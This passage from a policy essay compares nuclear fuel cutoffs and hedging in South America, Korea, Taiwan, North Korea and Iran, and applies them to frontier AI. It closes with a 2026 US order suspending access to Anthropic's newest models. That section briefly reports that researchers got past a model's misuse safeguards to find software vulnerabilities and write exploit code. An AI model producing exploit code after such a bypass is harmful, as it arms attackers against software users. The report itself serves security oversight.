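As these talks began, Brazilian officials were already considering whether to speed up national enrichment and reprocessing projects. Patti and Spektor do not know how seriously the military rulers took the idea. But by the end of the decade, Brazil had a secret program alongside the German one. Its navy developed centrifuges in facilities that no international inspector visited, and in September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered enrichment. By then, the air force had drilled a deep shaft suitable for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon.

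The official program did much worse. The jet nozzle never became a commercial process, and only one of the eight German reactors has ever entered service. The United States and West Germany refused to sell Brazil centrifuges, which would have been subject to inspection. The refusal delayed Brazil by years, but the centrifuges it eventually got were not open to inspectors.

### Argentina's secret plant

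In 1968, before any American cutoff, Argentina ordered a West German power reactor that ran on natural uranium, partly to avoid depending on the United States for enriched fuel. As a result, its electricity plans suffered little when the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders in 1974.

Under the 1978 Act, the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentine research reactors. Argentina also needed this fuel for the reactors it hoped to export. In 1978 its atomic energy commission began work on a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope passes through slightly more easily.

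The military government revealed the plant on November 18, 1983, three weeks before it handed power to an elected president. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) calls this a "surprise announcement." Argentina had a working enrichment process about five years after deciding to develop one, and American intelligence had not anticipated it.

The plant was still far from industrial operation. An American intelligence assessment summarized by the Wilson Center (1985) judged that Argentina had achieved at least a proof of principle, and expected full operation only in 1987 or 1988. It also concluded that Argentina was still developing facilities that could support a weapons effort. Pilcaniyeu ran until 1989, then sat idle until the government formally restarted it in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation*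 (2010).

### How much the cutoffs explain

Brazil's nuclear ambitions predated its grievance over American supply. In 1967 its military government explicitly decided to keep open the possibility of building a nuclear explosive. In the late 1960s West German officials offered to install a secret centrifuge plant in Brazil. According to Brazil's chief nuclear negotiator, whom Patti and Spektor cite, the United States threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric projects if Brazil accepted, and Brazil declined the offer. Brazil opened talks with West Germany in mid-February 1974, three months before India's nuclear test led suppliers to tighten their rules and six months before the AEC announced conditional contracts.

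The supply shock still strengthened officials who argued that no foreign supplier was safe, and it gave Brazil a respectable reason to seek technology it already wanted. The best evidence that fuel mattered comes from late 1976, when the United States again offered reliable supply and Brazil became willing to discuss a moratorium. But Brazil may have been responding to pressure as much as to the offer, because it had also heard rumors that West Germany might abandon the deal, and a Dutch campaign was threatening its alternative source of enriched uranium.

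Western European utilities had as much reason as Brazil to doubt American supply. They had 33 requests pending with the AEC in June 1974, and GAO's figures imply that only six became firm contracts. But Western Europe already had two enrichment consortia in development, Urenco and Eurodif, which openly offered commercial alternatives. Unreliable supply gave customers a reason to diversify, but it does not explain why Brazil chose secrecy or drilled a test shaft.

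The case for a causal link is stronger in Argentina, where the secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu followed the American law within months. But Argentina had chosen natural uranium ten years earlier, which shows that it wanted independence before the United States had cut anything off. The plant extended this policy to the one area where Argentina still needed American help. It began as a substitution hedge, because it would replace fuel that Argentina could no longer buy, but an enrichment plant without inspectors can also be used for a breakout.

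Rivalry between Argentina and Brazil explains less than one might expect. Patti and Spektor find that Brazilian officials did not worry about provoking Argentina, whose government shared their dislike of the new nuclear rules. The two countries signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Before Argentina announced its enrichment success in 1983, its president, Bignone, wrote to tell his Brazilian counterpart about it and said he hoped it would help regional integration. He would have had little reason to do this if his government had seen the plant mainly as a weapon against Brazil.

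Military rule probably explains the secrecy better than it explains enrichment itself. Brazil's civilian president closed the Cachimbo shaft in 1990, and in 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities and open all of them to the IAEA. Their elected governments dropped the parts of the programs that made sense only for a weapons option, but both countries kept enrichment and the capacity to make fuel.

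After Argentina's defeat in the Falklands in 1982, an American estimate summarized by the Wilson Center found that the country's military leaders were "emotionally" drawn to a weapons option but less able to pursue it. The war cannot have led to the plant at Pilcaniyeu, however, because work there had begun four years earlier.

### South Korea gives up a French plant

South Korea relied on the United States for nuclear fuel and for defense against North Korea. In 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops stationed there, over President Park Chung-hee's strong objections. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites a study in which the historian Se Young Jang calls the withdrawal a major catalyst for Park's decision to seek a nuclear weapons capability. Park started a secret program, the 890 Project, in the early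 1970s, and the collapse of South Vietnam in 1975 deepened his doubts about American protection.

South Korea negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France so that it could make plutonium. American diplomats started to connect the purchase with weapons in late 1974, when they also received a report that Park had told scientists to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence first thought South Korea might have a device by 1980. A longer study in January 1975 estimated that the country could have weapons and missiles to deliver them within ten years.

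The United States approached the other suppliers before confronting Seoul over the reprocessing plant. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and insisted that Seoul get its consent before reprocessing the reactor's fuel. It also pressed Park to ratify the NPT, which he did in April 1975. France's representative to the IAEA board told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales, and that France would not object if South Korea canceled, as long as someone reimbursed the French contractor, Saint-Gobain.

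South Korea refused at first. On September 8, 1975, Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Korean officials asked why Washington was "singling out" their country when Japan was buying a much larger French plant. Sneider replied that Japan was not on the demilitarized zone, and that the United States had to consider how China, the Soviet Union and North Korea would react. His answer made American permission depend on Korea's location, which Seoul could not change.

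American officials could also withhold financing. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, addressed to Kissinger, describes a proposed instruction for the embassy in Seoul to warn the Koreans that reprocessing could jeopardize American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending Export-Import Bank loan for Kori 2, their second American-built power reactor. In October, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the Korean ambassador that the French plant could yield 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, two and a half times the IAEA's 8 kg yardstick. The ambassador, who had argued that the plant was too small to matter, called the point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel.

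Some American officials suspected that Seoul was testing them. One document published by the National Security Archive describes "an element of bluff" in South Korea's position and recommends continued pressure, because the Koreans seemed to expect Washington to back down. The Diplomat reports that by December South Korea wanted something concrete in return for giving way. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* dates the end of the purchase to January 1976. South Korea accepted a nuclear research program in cooperation with the United States instead of the plant.

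The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes how South Korea's nuclear ambitions continued after 1975 and led the United States to threaten to break the alliance. Park could probably have found other financing for reactors, but no other country would have stationed tens of thousands of soldiers in South Korea.

### Taiwan promises three times

Taiwan's program had more advanced facilities. Albright and Gay, cited by the Taipei Times (1999), found that Taiwan began work in 1969 on a fuel plant, a reprocessing facility and a plutonium chemistry laboratory, with equipment from France, Germany, the United States and elsewhere. It also bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. Canada had supplied a research reactor well suited to making plutonium.

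In September 1976, after the IAEA found signs of work on plutonium and enrichment, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not develop reprocessing facilities. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that inspectors nonetheless detected attempts in 1977 to use a reactor's spent fuel outside the facility, in violation of safeguards.

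The United States then demanded that Taiwan shut down the research reactor, redirect its nuclear research toward electricity and agree on how to dispose of the spent fuel. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2007), the State Department gave its embassy a draft of the reply it wanted from Chiang. He accepted the basic demands in April 1977. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defense, its power reactors and their fuel, and could have lost that support by refusing.

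In 1978, for the third year in a row, American officials confronted Taiwan over secret nuclear research. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, stresses how hard Taiwan tried to resist despite its dependence on the United States. American pressure could stop an activity once it was discovered, but the same scientists stayed at the same institute after each promise Taiwan made.

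### What survived the settlements

Taiwan restarted its research reactor and continued weapons-related research into the 1980s. It wanted to be able to build a weapon at short notice, which makes the program an unusually clear breakout hedge. The United States learned the details from Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official and CIA informant who left Taiwan in January 1988. That month, around the time of Chiang's death and more than eleven years after his first promise, Washington forced Taiwan to close the reactor for good and end the program.

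Taiwan had given up its reprocessing work partly to keep American protection. In December 1978 the United States announced that it would recognize the government in Beijing and end its defense treaty with Taiwan. The treaty lapsed at the start of 1980, less than three years after the 1977 settlement. American law still provided for arms sales, but without the formal guarantee Taiwan had a better reason to hedge than when it promised to give up the work. This complicates any claim that American protection had removed that reason.

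South Korea's remaining work was much smaller. In 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000, without declaring either experiment. The enriched uranium weighed about 200 milligrams and averaged 10% uranium-235, although some of it reached 77%. The plutonium weighed about 0.7 grams, less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's 8 kg yardstick. Nobody could make a weapon from these quantities, but the work mattered because the scientists gained practice and because inspectors failed to notice the plutonium work for some two decades.

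The IAEA expressed serious concern but found no sign that the experiments had continued, and the South Korean government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. If so, the experiments added to the country's latent capability without being a deliberate hedge by the state. Burr reports a more recent Korean estimate that the country could produce a testable device in six to nine months. The estimate was made during a public debate about whether to build nuclear weapons, so whoever made it may have had an interest in making the task sound easy.

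South Korea still wants the reprocessing technology it failed to buy in 1975. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States does not give it the kind of general advance consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel that Japan obtained in 1988. In November 2025 the two governments said in a joint statement that the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to the existing agreement and American legal requirements. The United States also approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines. At the start of 2026, South Korea still had to negotiate permission to enrich and reprocess.

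Supporters of the change argue that a country with a large reactor fleet should not have to import all of its enriched fuel. This substitution argument is reasonable after the experience of 1974, but an enrichment plant would shorten breakout time whatever the reason for building it. South Korea has asked openly for the capability this time, and any plant would operate under inspection, so the request is easier to assess than the French purchase was.

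### Why Seoul and Taipei gave way

As the table shows, the United States had more to withhold from South Korea and Taiwan than from Argentina and Brazil. Inspectors could also examine more of the nuclear work in South Korea and Taiwan.

| Recipient | Main American benefit at risk | Other suppliers | Inspection in the late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Research reactor fuel | West Germany and Canada sold reactors | Imported facilities and materials |
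| Brazil | Power reactor fuel | West Germany sold reactors and fuel technology | Imported facilities and technology |
| South Korea | Troops, reactor finance, fuel | France would not resist cancellation | All declared nuclear material |
| Taiwan | Defense treaty, reactors, fuel | Several countries sold equipment | All declared nuclear material |

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that competition among suppliers helps nuclear technology spread because buyers can play sellers off against one another, whereas a cartel can deny them what they need. The four countries were seeking nuclear technology just as a cartel was forming. Gheorghe's *Market of Doom* dates the end of the competitive market to 1974 and the start of a regulated one to 1975, and it includes Brazil among the latecomers that faced restrictions enforced jointly by suppliers.

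Her argument helps explain why South Korea's French option disappeared while Brazil's German one survived. France stood to lose only a small sale and wanted only compensation, whereas West Germany risked the largest export contract in its history at a time when its reactor manufacturer was short of cash. An alternative supplier protects a recipient only if it has enough at stake to withstand American pressure, and even West Germany had withheld the centrifuges from Brazil.

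A supplier cartel controls what a country can buy, but the country may still learn to make the technology itself. Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment during Gheorghe's regulated period. Neither built a bomb, so her account of proliferation still holds, but the cartel did not prevent them from acquiring latent capability.

Military protection gave the United States leverage over South Korea and Taiwan that it lacked in South America. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from West Germany's pursuit of nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee alone may not restrain an ally, and that the protector may also need to threaten to abandon it. South Korea fits this well. Park started the 890 Project while American troops were defending his country, and gave up the French plant when Washington put the wider relationship in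 question. Brazil and Argentina did not rely on American troops to survive, so the United States had no comparable threat to make.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, puts less weight on direct coercion and more on an ally's economic and technological dependence. The Korean case cannot settle this disagreement, because American officials put both reactor financing and the alliance at risk. Brazil offers some evidence that economic dependence alone is not enough to restrain a state, since it needed American fuel and still signed a nuclear deal with West Germany. But Lanoszka has in mind states that also depend on the United States for their defense, and Brazil did not.

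The United States made South Korea comply by threatening a loss much like the one that South Korea had feared when it began to hedge. Nixon's troop withdrawal was not a punishment for anything South Korea had done, so in the terms of the earlier example it raised p, the perceived risk of a wrongful cutoff, and Park started a weapons program. The American warnings of 1975 raised q, the risk of losing protection after a breach, and he gave up the plant. But threatening abandonment also reminds an ally that abandonment is possible. Korda (2018) finds that relying only on guarantees or only on threats is likely to encourage allies to hedge. For a threat to work without making an ally want more insurance, the ally has to believe that its protector will stay if it complies. Carter's 1977 plan to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea, and the end of Taiwan's defense treaty, made that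 harder to believe.

Inspections helped the United States make more precise threats. The IAEA's findings in Taiwan gave Washington specific violations to raise with Chiang, whereas Argentina worked at Pilcaniyeu for five years without admitting an inspector. But access did not guarantee detection. Inspectors missed South Korea's laboratory experiments, and the United States needed an informant inside Taiwan's program. Inspectors were best at finding reactors, spent fuel and large plants, which a state needs to build a weapon but not to keep its experts in practice.

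These four cases cannot show which of the three conditions mattered most, because the conditions occurred together. South Korea and Taiwan had American protection and broad inspections, and their foreign suppliers had little reason to defy Washington. Argentina and Brazil were less constrained in all three respects. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* compares Brazil and South Korea with Iran and Pakistan, and attributes the mixed results partly to Washington's failure to put nonproliferation consistently ahead of other interests. Kissinger coordinated the campaign against South Korea's plant but chose to accommodate Brazil's. This uneven pressure makes it harder to attribute the different outcomes to differences between the two countries.

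## North Korea and Iran: deals that froze capability without removing it

Justen's suggestion that China could halt its frontier AI program without dismantling it has two nuclear precedents. North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 accepted limits on their nuclear programs in return for benefits that the United States and its partners could withdraw, and both kept much of what they needed to restart. North Korea restarted its reactor within four months of the decision to stop sending it oil, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Iran kept to its limits for a year after the United States left the deal, then exceeded them step by step. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025.

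### Oil and reactors for a freeze

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the United States seriously considered using force to stop the program, according to GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework*.

That October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea would freeze the reactor, its reprocessing plant and construction of two larger reactors. The United States would arrange for two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making weapons plutonium, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first light-water reactor was ready. A consortium called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, would supply the reactors and the oil. The oil was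 easier to revoke because KEDO could stop deliveries after any shipment.

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea would give up its means of restarting its nuclear program only late in the process. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, inspectors would get full access to investigate the country's past nuclear activities once KEDO had built a significant portion of the reactors, but before it delivered their key nuclear components. The spent fuel would leave the country as those components began to arrive. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities by the time the second reactor was complete.

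The project never reached any of these points. American-funded crews sealed the rods in containers between 1996 and 2000, but the containers stayed at Yongbyon, along with the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the people who knew how to run them. KEDO broke ground for the new reactors only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. By then it could not expect to finish the first reactor, originally planned for 2003, before 2008. North Korea had contributed to the delay by firing a long-range missile in 1998.

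The freeze still achieved a lot. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. He must have assumed that North Korea would have finished the two larger reactors, which it never did.

### Insurance or cheating?

In October 2002, the American diplomat James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with intelligence about a secret uranium enrichment program. Washington announced that the officials had admitted to the program, although North Korea at first denied having done so. Enrichment would have breached the agreement, because North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment.

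Lawrence (2020) notes in *Normalization by Other Means* that standard accounts of the secret program fall into two camps. One camp holds that North Korea took the oil to buy time and always meant to build a bomb by another route. President George W. Bush argued in March 2003 that the United States had kept its side of the agreement while North Korea was enriching uranium (Nautilus Institute, *DPRK Briefing Book*). The timing gives this view some support, because North Korea obtained centrifuges from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan around the late 1990s, when oil was arriving and the first reactor was not yet overdue. Secrecy also fits cheating better than insurance, since a hidden capability cannot discourage a provider from cutting off the oil.

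In the other account, enrichment was North Korea's hedge against the United States failing to deliver what it had promised. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, says North Korea followed a dual-track strategy of diplomacy and nuclear development. In slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022), he calls the claim that North Korea cheated on every agreement neither true nor helpful. Leon Sigal, reviewing Hecker and Elliot Serbin's book *Hinge Points*, adds that North Korea hoped for a fundamentally better relationship with Washington and would have accepted major constraints on its weapons in return.

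Hedging could explain the centrifuge program even though North Korea already had insurance in its spent fuel. It would have had to send that fuel abroad before KEDO finished the reactors, and the reactors would then have needed imported fuel for decades. A state worried about this later dependence had a reason to want a second option. American hostility is a weaker explanation for the program's origin, because the centrifuge purchases came before Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002 and before a leaked nuclear review named it as a possible target that same year.

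The two accounts differ mainly over what North Korea would have done if the reactors had arrived on time, which nobody can now observe. This difference mattered less for the agreement itself, because a breakout hedge that the agreement forbids is a breach whatever the motive. A provider that discovers such a hedge also cannot reliably tell whether the state intends it as insurance or as preparation for breakout.

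The Bush administration could still have tried to repair the deal. According to the Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, North Korea had only a fledgling centrifuge program in October 2002 and probably no highly enriched uranium. But some officials wanted to end the deal. John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, later wrote that the intelligence "was the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework."

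### How fast the freeze ended

KEDO's board announced on November 14, 2002, that it would suspend oil shipments from December. It let a tanker already at sea deliver its 47,000 tons, but made later shipments depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment program, according to the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that South Korea, Japan and some American officials had warned that an outright cutoff could lead North Korea to restart its frozen plutonium program. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute called the suspension *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid* and thought it would soon lead to a crisis.

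North Korea announced on December 12 that it would restart the frozen facilities. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*, the country cut the inspectors' seals between December 22 and 24 and had begun moving fresh fuel to the reactor by December 26. The last inspectors left on December 31. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, and the reactor was running by the end of February.

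The stored rods were a more urgent problem than the reactor, which made only about 6 kg of plutonium a year. The rods already held 25 to 30 kg, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 21 January 2004*. The Congressional Research Service (2004) estimated that this was enough plutonium for five or six weapons. It reported that North Korean officials claimed as early as April 2003 to have finished reprocessing the rods, though few people believed them. According to the Taipei Times (2004), North Korea said it reprocessed them from January to June 2003. When Hecker visited in January 2004, the storage pond was empty, but his delegation could not confirm what had happened to all the plutonium.

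On the American account, KEDO's cutoff was not wrongful because it punished a North Korean breach. North Korea still benefited from having kept the frozen facilities. In trying to stop a uranium program in its early stages, the United States lost the freeze on a plutonium program that was ready to restart. Conditionality gives a provider little control if its main penalty also frees the recipient from the restraint the provider most values.

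### The calculation behind Iran's one-year limit

Iran's deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, was much more precise. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions on Iran's oil, banks and trade. American law still required the president to renew the sanctions waivers every few months, which made the sanctions relief unusually easy to revoke.

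The negotiators chose the limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, the American government estimated that it needed two to three months. This breakout time depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast the centrifuges can do it. Engineers measure both in separative work units:

breakout time = work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

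The target is 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, in material enriched to 90%. The figures below are based on each centrifuge providing an assumed 0.9 separative work units a year.

| Starting point | Centrifuges running | Work still needed (units) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tonnes of 3.67% uranium, as before the deal | 10,000 | 1,460 | 2 months |
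| The same stock | 5,060 | 1,460 | 4 months |
| 300 kg of 3.67% gas, then natural uranium | 5,060 | 4,400 | just under a year |
| Enough 60% uranium for one bomb | 5,060 | 60 | 5 days |

These idealized figures ignore the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and to build a weapon once Iran has made the uranium. But they show that the stockpile limit lengthened breakout time more than the centrifuge limit did. Halving the number of centrifuges adds two months, while removing the enriched uranium adds almost eight more.

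In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia, from where it could not easily get it back. It stored some 13,000 surplus centrifuges under IAEA seal at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and kept its engineers working on better centrifuges. The deal removed the most useful material and froze the machines, whereas the Agreed Framework had left both in North Korea. An AI agreement might face a similar choice between removing and freezing a partly trained frontier model, since a saved copy would spare its owner much of the work of restarting.

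### Iran's response to a wrongful cutoff

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018, and restored the sanctions over the following six months. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. But the day after his announcement, the IAEA's director general repeated the agency's finding that Iran was implementing its nuclear commitments. Iran thus lost the sanctions relief while still keeping its side of the deal. Responsible Statecraft (2023) compares Trump's decision with the end of the Agreed Framework, arguing that in both cases critics worried about distant dangers and removed barriers to nearer ones.

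Iran continued to observe the limits for a year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. Most European companies left anyway because they feared American penalties. In May 2019 Iran announced it would reduce its compliance in stages. It exceeded the stockpile limit and the 3.67% enrichment limit in July, resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow plant in November, and dropped the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. Inspectors could still monitor the program, and Iran said it would reverse the steps if it regained sanctions relief.

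The later steps are harder to explain as a measured reply to the cutoff. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021, after assassins killed its leading nuclear scientist and parliament passed a law requiring the nuclear program to expand. It restricted inspections in February and started enriching to 60% in April, days after sabotage at Natanz. By then Joe Biden was president and his diplomats were discussing a return to the deal. Iran was probably also seeking leverage in those talks and responding to the attacks on its program.

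According to the IAEA, Iran had about 43 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in May 2022, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Accumulating it took Iran about three years, while North Korea says it needed only a few months to process its stored rods. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was not going as fast as it could, but removing the enriched uranium in 2015 must have slowed it down. Iran's stock reached 182 kg in October 2024 and 409 kg in May 2025.

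### The strikes and their aftermath

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day. On June 22, American bombers struck Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit Isfahan. American officials said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by about two years, while a leaked American intelligence report estimated a few months.

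Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% just before the attack. Sixty percent of that is 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Iran has barred inspectors from the bombed sites since the attack. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 deal's "snapback" clause to restore United Nations sanctions, which removed another benefit.

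New talks opened in February 2026. On February 27 the IAEA reported that it could not determine the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil.

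A memorandum in June declared an end to the fighting and gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The text in Semafor's *Read the Iran deal, as told by the US* offered Iran immediate waivers for its oil exports and the use of its frozen funds. Iran would keep its nuclear program at its current level. The two governments would decide later what to do with the enriched uranium, with dilution inside Iran as the minimum. An American official quoted in the International Business Times' *US Releases 14-Point Memorandum of Understanding with Iran on Nuclear Issues* described the relief as "a dial" that Washington would turn up as Iran's behavior improved.

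The new arrangement was another freeze with revocable benefits, and it failed quickly. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says that fighting resumed after 15 days. In early September, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. The board voted 23 to 3 for the referral, but Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

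On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported that it still could not account for the 440.9 kg, or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Together these stocks are about 45 times what the 2015 deal allowed. The IAEA has also asked for design information on an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

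### Why a recipient insists on keeping something

A recipient that retains capability can respond if the other side breaks its promise, which may be the only reason it signs. Iran's negotiating history supports this. For about a decade, the United States and its partners pressed Iran to stop enriching uranium altogether, while its centrifuges increased from fewer than 200 to about 19,000. The talks that produced the 2015 deal advanced after the Obama administration accepted some enrichment. But Iran also had other reasons to keep its program, including national pride and the money it had already spent.

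Iran's demands since the cutoff are easier to interpret as insurance. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council insists the enriched uranium will stay in the country. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stock and never resume enrichment. In Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*, Araghchi asks what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later. The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and the short-lived June memorandum support his doubts.

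Libya shows what a recipient risks by surrendering everything. Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear weapons program, and American aircraft soon flew out centrifuge parts, uranium gas and weapon designs. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 it joined a NATO air campaign during Libya's civil war, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry concluded that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya easier to invade, which overstates the case. Libya had enjoyed the benefits for years, the intervention followed Gaddafi's attacks on an uprising, and much of his centrifuge equipment was still in crates when he gave it up. Nobody knows whether he could have built a bomb by 2011. Still, other governments could reasonably conclude that giving up a program does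 not bring lasting protection.

A state that can respond to a cutoff may still not recover the benefit it lost. North Korea recovered some of it. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and in 2007 it shut down the Yongbyon reactor again in exchange for a new supply of fuel oil. Iran's centrifuges did not bring back sanctions relief, but Iran regained part of its oil income through a substitution hedge, selling to Chinese refiners at a discount. When Washington offered waivers again in June 2026, the first gain the American official named was reopening the Strait of Hormuz, so the strait had probably given Iran more leverage than the uranium.

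The retained capability did not prevent the cutoffs either. The Bush administration received clear warnings about the plutonium at Yongbyon, and Trump knew that Iran could resume enrichment. A threat to restart prevents a cutoff only if the provider fears a restart more than it dislikes the deal.

### Capability as a target

The equipment a state keeps in case it is wrongfully cut off would also speed up a deliberate breach. A hostile government may decide not to wait to find out which use the state intends. If breakout takes a year, that government has time to confirm a warning, consult allies and try sanctions, but if it takes a week, the government has to act on suspicion or accept that it may be too late.

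A latent program is also safer to attack than a finished arsenal, because the state cannot yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either had started operating. The United States had similar reasons to consider bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in response. Iran's missiles and allied militias were a weaker deterrent by 2025, after a year of Israeli attacks on both.

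Latent capability does not always invite attack. Japan has more weapons-usable material at home than Iran ever had, but it also allows open inspections and is allied with the United States. Iran kept some capability under the 2015 deal and faced no airstrikes over it while the deal lasted. Israel and the United States attacked after Iran cut its breakout time from about a year to days. Iran would probably not have gone so far if the United States had kept to the deal, so the wrongful cutoff contributed to the danger that the strikes were meant to remove.

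The attacks did not remove Iran's nuclear capability, and they gave Iran a reason to hide what was left. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and both rounds of attacks did follow critical IAEA findings. Satellite images show regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran is thought to store its most enriched uranium. Without access, the IAEA cannot tell whether any of the uranium has been moved.

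## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models and Europe's response

Access to a hosted AI model can end on the day a government orders it suspended. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and that evening the company withdrew them from everyone, including Americans. By comparison, North Korea received one more tanker of oil after KEDO voted to suspend deliveries, and Iran had six months before all the American sanctions returned.

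This was the first large cutoff of frontier AI. European politicians treated it as proof that the continent needed its own models and data centers, and the European Union (EU) has since announced large sums for both. But most of the programs in those announcements had been made public before the order.

### The order and its end

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans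 lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team had raised the problem with the White House.

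An American official confirmed the order to Reuters (*Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). For years, American export controls on AI had focused on chips and the tools for making them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

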